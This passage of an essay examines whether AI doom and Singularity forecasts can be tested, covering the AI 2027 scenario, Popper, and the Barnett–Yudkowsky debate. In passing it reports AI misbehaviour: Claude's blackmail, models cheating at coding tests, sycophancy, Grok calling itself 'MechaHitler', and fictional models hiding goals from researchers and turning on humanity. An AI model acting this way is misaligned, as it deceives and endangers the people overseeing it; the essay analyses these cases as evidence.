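The medians are based on only 41 predictions, but the groups seem to differ. The medians for the two kinds of AI researcher are 18 years apart, which may be because people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it. Publicity may also affect the dates, since AI Impacts found that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer a survey, often by around a decade.

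The 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fit poorly with Kelly's suggestion that people place the Singularity just within their own lifetimes. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Kelly's idea also implies that older forecasters should expect shorter waits, but in AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between age and predicted wait is practically zero (−0.017).

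Armstrong and Sotala concluded that anyone who gives a date for AI should be much less certain of it. They pointed out that experts do well when they get quick feedback, and that nobody forecasting the first human-level AI had any. They also distinguished work that mostly takes time and money from work that needs a new insight, which is much harder to schedule. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought nobody could date and which AI found 14 years later.

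Still, the cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years shows only that many forecasters had poor reasons for their dates. If human-level AI ever arrives, someone who said "in twenty years" will have been right, and it may be the people who said so around 2010.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives its forecasters feedback that earlier ones lacked, because it describes AI progress period by period from 2025, with numbers that anyone can check. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, before anyone has superintelligence. In the "race" ending, which is a version of the doom prediction, OpenBrain keeps going, superintelligence arrives around the end of the year, and the AIs later kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, superintelligence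 comes later and people manage to keep control.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, formerly worked at OpenAI. His 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" had held up well enough that Scott Alexander called it a "basically reasonable history" of the following years in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, though Alexander is also a co-author of the new scenario. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for the scenario's events, but each of them thought a later date more likely than not.

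In February 2026 they graded the part of the scenario that covered 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each measured quantity moved compared with the scenario, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of the prediction. The results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best real score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
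- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its market value was several months behind schedule.
- The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months. The real lead was two months at most.
- The length of programming task that AI could finish was growing at 104% of the predicted pace by the authors' own model, but at 66% by the graph they had published, which contained an error.

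The authors judged most of their descriptions to be on schedule too, such as AI assistants that order food but struggle to find regular users, though they admitted that some were easy predictions. They had also predicted that AIs would stop causing incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 unless a user encouraged them. A possible counterexample came in 2025, when Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of that behaviour, so the authors left the grade open.

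Averaging the categories gives an overall figure of 65%, while counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The authors averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise dominate. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as test scores and data centres, while the speed-up in AI research, which drives the rest of the scenario, had reached only 17% of its predicted level. One reply was that the companies' revenue, a better sign of real usefulness, had since passed the scenario's figure.

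*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) uses the grade to correct the scenario's timetable. In the scenario, the takeoff lasts all of 2027, from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 stretches those periods to 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A later update to the paper put the pace at about 75% as of July. By the same arithmetic, the takeoff would then run from August 2027 to the end of 2028.

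This correction assumes that every part of the scenario runs late by the same proportion. But the scenario centers on a feedback loop. Progress could quickly catch up with the schedule if the loop starts, and if it doesn't, being 75% on schedule in 2026 is very weak evidence about 2028.

### The revision of November 2026

The authors' own dates moved later and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. By the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved the dates only slightly in their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt somewhat more confident.

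Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic sharply changed the views of Lifland and colleagues. They wrote in their November update that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold speed-up the report implied. By METR's figures, progress was now ahead of the scenario in the area where it had been furthest behind.

All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human research team without AI. They also put the chance of superintelligence before 2028 at 35–65%.

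They reached the date for the AI researcher in several ways. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to versions that fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The rough agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the methods share much of their evidence, and METR's partly redacted report was the biggest source.

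A model that gave less than a 4% chance to what happened within three months also needs more than new data. Lifland and colleagues considered possible explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusions. Mowshowitz agrees that the forecast dates should move earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. He also argues that anyone who had listened to the companies should have changed their forecasts months before.

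The new forecast is unusually easy to test, since most of it concerns the next 13 months. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and the forecasters are urging companies and governments to do that. If they succeed, there could be no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and its absence would not show whether the forecast was wrong.

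## Why the predictions resist testing

Predictions about the Singularity are hard to test, partly because of the subject and partly because of how people have worded them. Most have no deadline, and some could be consistent with almost anything that happens in the next ten years. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast does have a deadline, the end of 2027.

### What a test requires

Karl Popper, an Austrian-British philosopher, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces this idea to a contrast that struck him as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that massive bodies bend light, and astronomers' observations in 1919 could have refuted it, while the followers of Freud and Adler could explain anything a patient did. Popper concluded that a theory gains real support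 only from tests it might have failed, and that people must agree beforehand which results would refute it. Marxists, he argued, did make real predictions, but when these failed they added assumptions until the theory fitted the facts again.

Scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune there. The philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if they had found nothing. They would probably have blamed the atmosphere or a belt of asteroids and kept Newton's laws. Revising a theory to explain a failed prediction is therefore not always cheating, but repeated revisions that yield no new discoveries are a reason to doubt the theory.

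The 1960 population equation was an exemplary prediction by Popper's standard. Most forecasts are vaguer, and a Bayesian test suits them better because it allows for degrees of support. The test compares two views by multiplying the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each view. If the probability is the same under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

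Suppose someone gives the doom vision a 30% chance, the ascension vision 30%, and slow progress with no Singularity 40% (the numbers are made up). Then AI proves several famous theorems. Later, researchers put a new model in situations unlike those in its training, and it behaves as its developers intended.

| | Doom | Ascension | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 30% | 40% |
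| Chance of the proofs on this view | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Probability after the proofs | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Chance of the good behaviour on this view | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Probability after the good behaviour | 29% | 57% | 14% |

Each update multiplies every probability by the chance below it, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. The proofs make doom more likely, but the added probability comes only from slow progress. Doom and ascension remain equally likely because people who held either view expected the proofs equally. The behaviour test does separate them. If the model had misbehaved, doom would have risen to 64% and ascension fallen to 21%.

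The proofs of 2026 are evidence against the view that AI would stall, but they don't help decide between Yudkowsky's prediction of doom and Kurzweil's view. When two views imply the same events, those events can't test one against the other, and it is unfair to call only one of the views unfalsifiable.

### What gets in the way

Much of today's evidence fits all three predictions. If millions of people let a chatbot do their thinking, Kurzweil can call it an early extension of the mind, Mir can call it immersion, and Yudkowsky can point out that people are handing control to machines whose goals nobody chose.

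Anyone who holds the strong form of the event horizon claim predicts nothing about life after superhuman minds arrive, so nothing that happens then could prove them wrong. Kurzweil rejects the claim, so later events could prove him wrong. Yudkowsky is partly protected because he predicts the outcome but not what the AI will want or how it will win. Mir says that the age after the final reversal will be nonhuman, which leaves little to check.

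Vague terms make all three visions hard to test, especially ascension and fusion. Altman and Musk could announce that the Singularity had begun because they used the word for something milder than Vinge did. "Merge" is just as vague, since it can mean nanobots in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. Grba argues that vague terms such as superintelligence and singularity make room for unfounded claims. In his 2007 essay on three schools for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky complained about an old definition of the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. If development ever slows down, that definition will have been met, whatever else happens.

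A reader can sometimes extract a testable claim that the author did not state. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) recommends looking for the most reasonable testable version, even if the author would reject it. The result is usually weaker than the original. For example, a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance seems to rule out superintelligence, but it allows a program that beats every human in every situation a human will ever meet. Similarly, "People will spend more and more of their waking hours on digital media" is an easily tested version of Mir's forecast, but it leaves out the merger.

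Kurzweil dates his predictions, but Yudkowsky and Mir don't, so theirs have no deadline by which they must come true. A forecaster could give a rate instead of a date. Someone who expects a 10% chance of superintelligence each year expects only a 35% chance of ten years without it (0.9¹⁰), so ten years without it would count against their forecast. Without a date or a rate, nobody can say how much those years should count. Yudkowsky would also need to say how long people might survive once a superintelligence exists. Otherwise, defenders of his prediction could always say that the superintelligence is waiting to act.

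The doom prediction is falsifiable in principle. It holds that no superintelligence built with present methods will leave people alive, so one counterexample would refute it. But testing it would require building such a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky wants to prevent, and if he is right, nobody would survive to record the result. Mir predicts a final reversal, which any people who had merged with AI could confirm if it came. Because he gives no date, however, no number of years without one could refute his claim.

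Ordinary risk estimates avoid this problem because they concern events that happen many times. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts "P(doom)", the probability that AI ends humanity, with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to estimate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone could repeat his calculation, but P(doom) can't be calculated this way because nobody has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence.

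Forecasts can also change the behaviour they predict. If Yudkowsky persuades governments to ban superintelligence, or frightens companies into finding much better methods, people will survive and his claim will remain untested. Kurzweil's forecast may help fulfil itself by attracting money and talent to brain implants. Mir thinks nobody can alter the outcome, so by his account his forecast should not affect it.

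### Popper's argument against predicting history

Popper also believed that he could prove, from logic alone, that nobody can predict the course of history. His target was what he called historicism, the view that social scientists should forecast history by discovering its laws, rhythms or trends. He put the proof in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which also opens the Spanish edition, *La miseria del historicismo* (Popper, 1972):

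1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would serve as a basis for prediction.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim.

The argument depends on its second step. Popper's informal reason for it is that people can't know today what they will discover only tomorrow. In a formal proof published elsewhere, he tries to show that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. The predictor would reach them too late for them to count as predictions. If the proof is sound, even a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries.

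*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, objects that Popper's informal reason is true only by definition, because he no longer counts a discovery as future knowledge if someone correctly foresees it. Similarly, students can't answer questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that any such questions exist. The objection is logically right, though history gives good reason to expect discoveries that no one foresaw.

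Popper said that his argument ruled out only forecasts of events that new knowledge could influence, and left room to test social theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. But even to forecast a discovery, a forecaster may need only its outline. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. Most forecasts of the Singularity are outlines of this kind.

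A blogger asks in *Can we predict the future course of history?* how Kurzweil would respond to the second step of Popper's argument. Kurzweil would probably answer that he forecasts the overall pace of computing, not the inventions behind it. But Popper also objected to treating trends as laws, since a law holds everywhere and a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. He thought historicists had made this mistake partly because technical progress impressed them so much.

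Armstrong and colleagues suggest judging how fragile a trend is by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still appear. Hanson's series of growth jumps is fragile by this test, because farming or industry could easily have started much earlier or later. Moore's law is more robust, as they found it hard to imagine anything breaking it while technological civilisation lasted, except perhaps the absence of a free market, since Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones. So Popper's argument weakens Kurzweil's curve for computing much less than it weakens the prediction of a merger with AI, which depends on particular discoveries, such as how a brain stores a fact, that no curve for computing power can predict.

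Yudkowsky's prediction largely avoids Popper's objection to unconditional long-term forecasts because it is conditional. Popper thought that most predictions in natural science take the form "if X happens, Y will happen". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed unconditional long-term forecasts only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive, such as the solar system, which is why people can predict eclipses but not revolutions. The central sentence of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in segyges's *Counting Arguments and AI*, says that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. An unforeseen breakthrough in alignment would not contradict this, because the prediction covers only AI built with roughly today's knowledge. But "anything remotely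 like" is so loose that if a superintelligence turned out friendly, a defender could say its makers had used different methods.

Mir is the kind of historicist Popper had in mind. He makes an unconditional forecast about the whole of history from a rule that he believes governs all media. The forecast depends heavily on technology that nobody has invented yet, as Levinson's forecast for television did.

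### The charge that the doom vision is unfalsifiable

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the sharpest attack on the testability of the doom prediction. Its three writers founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and they have an interest in the matter because critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about present training methods, so it should imply something about present models. If it has implications only for future superintelligences, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They don't demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. But Yudkowsky and Soares's chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals cites almost no research, and spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and over 1,400 on an imaginary AI company.

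The book's online appendix offers six kinds of incident as evidence, including Claude's blackmail, models that cheat at coding, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares write that these are just what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is human behaviour and that such incidents are rare.

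They object even more strongly to how the book treats good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because companies trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anyone. A co-worker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave, and have explained each surprise afterwards as consistent with their view.

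Barnett and colleagues also think that a child's upbringing is a better comparison for AI training than evolution is. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. Children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest reliably grow up to condemn it. Barnett and colleagues also deny that there will be a single critical test. Microsoft would be hard for anyone to shut down, yet it is too weak to conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can find and fix faults. They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science.

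### How far the replies succeed

When Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that some dangers might appear only in very capable systems, so people have to reason about them from what they already know. This is a legitimate way to predict an event that has never happened, but the prediction is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this on a small scale, so they calculated how fast the burning air would gain and lose energy, and concluded that the fire would go out. They had measurements and well-tested physics for the main steps of that calculation. People who predict doom have nothing comparable for how a superintelligence's goals would form or how much its intelligence would help it in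 a conflict.

The premise that training gives AI unintended goals can be tested now. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, by the LessWrong commenter S.K., is the most detailed reply to Barnett and colleagues. It defends the premise with the example of a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users although OpenAI's rules forbade it. The later experiments on o3 and Claude tested the premise directly, with mixed results. So Barnett and colleagues were right that the book offers little evidence for its main premise, but wrong to suggest that nobody could get testable predictions from it.

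Their argument that the incidents were human and not alien is also flawed, because a model that learned from human writing will nearly always misbehave in ways that resemble things people have done. The "human drives" theory can therefore explain almost any incident. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's fixation on spirals as a possible exception, and notes that the MechaHitler episode apparently followed a short instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Few people would call themselves Hitler after an employer gave them that instruction. In any case, human motives would not make a superintelligence safe, since, as another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked, a superintelligent human with selfish aims could be disastrous too.

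Under the Bayesian rule, both sides are partly right about good behaviour. Anyone who counts blackmail as evidence for doom has to count its absence as evidence against it. In the table, misbehaviour would have raised the probability of doom to 64%, and good behaviour lowered it to 29%. The two effects need not be equal, however. If nearly all models would behave well in everyday use whatever their goals, each pleasant conversation is very weak evidence against doom, while a rare betrayal is strong evidence for it. S.K. similarly argues that the absence of murderous plots is weak evidence, since no present model could carry one out and a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. That is plausible, but it implies that the best-known evidence from everyday use can't test the theory yet. The cookie example also assumes what is in dispute. People trust colleagues because they have long experience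 of human beings, but they have only a few years' experience of chatbots and none of superintelligence.

S.K. responds to the point about gradual improvement with a scene from *AI 2027* in which researchers miss a model's bad goals because they can't read its reasoning, and the model's successor turns against them. The scene illustrates how step-by-step repair could fail, but it doesn't establish that it will, because it is fictional.

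The last reply is that nobody can wait for proof if the outcome is extinction. S.K. imagines a superintelligence with a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, and says that nobody should build it. Most people would agree, and it follows that a policy needs a reasonable estimate of the risk, not certainty. But this argument is about what to do, and doesn't make the prediction more likely to be true. The 20% still needs evidence, because otherwise any story that ended in extinction could justify a worldwide ban.

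### What would count against each prediction

Kurzweil has gone furthest in saying what would prove him wrong. Judges will decide his bet with Kapor, which matters because he has graded his own forecasts generously. He has also given dates for the merger, but they need a test as clear as the one in the bet. For example, he could say that he will have been wrong if by 2040 no healthy person can recall a fact that a machine sent directly to their brain.

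In 2017 Yudkowsky bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would wipe out humanity before the start of 2030. Caplan paid him $100 upfront, since nobody could collect after extinction, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if Caplan was right. But these terms match a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a person might accept without expecting the world to end. Losing the bet also would not refute a forecast of doom that gives no date.

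A better commitment would concern goals. Yudkowsky could name a set of experiments like the one on o3, to be run on each new generation of models after long reinforcement learning, and say how far his estimate would fall if the models kept their intended goals every time. If he objected that results from weak models are little guide to strong ones, he could say what he would accept instead, such as a method that infers a model's goals from its internal workings and correctly predicts its behavior when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

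Mir would need to add the most to make his prediction testable, starting with a date and a way to tell whether a machine has the self-consciousness his definition requires. He could also say what evidence would count against the trend that is supposed to lead to the final reversal. If people in rich countries spent less time on digital media for ten years running, even though the media kept getting better, that would be strong evidence against his idea that people push every medium to its limit.

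Barnett and colleagues could do the same for their own view that people can fix AI's faults as they appear. They might agree in advance to become less confident if one serious fault, such as seeking the grader's approval, kept coming back in new models after companies had tried for several years to remove it.
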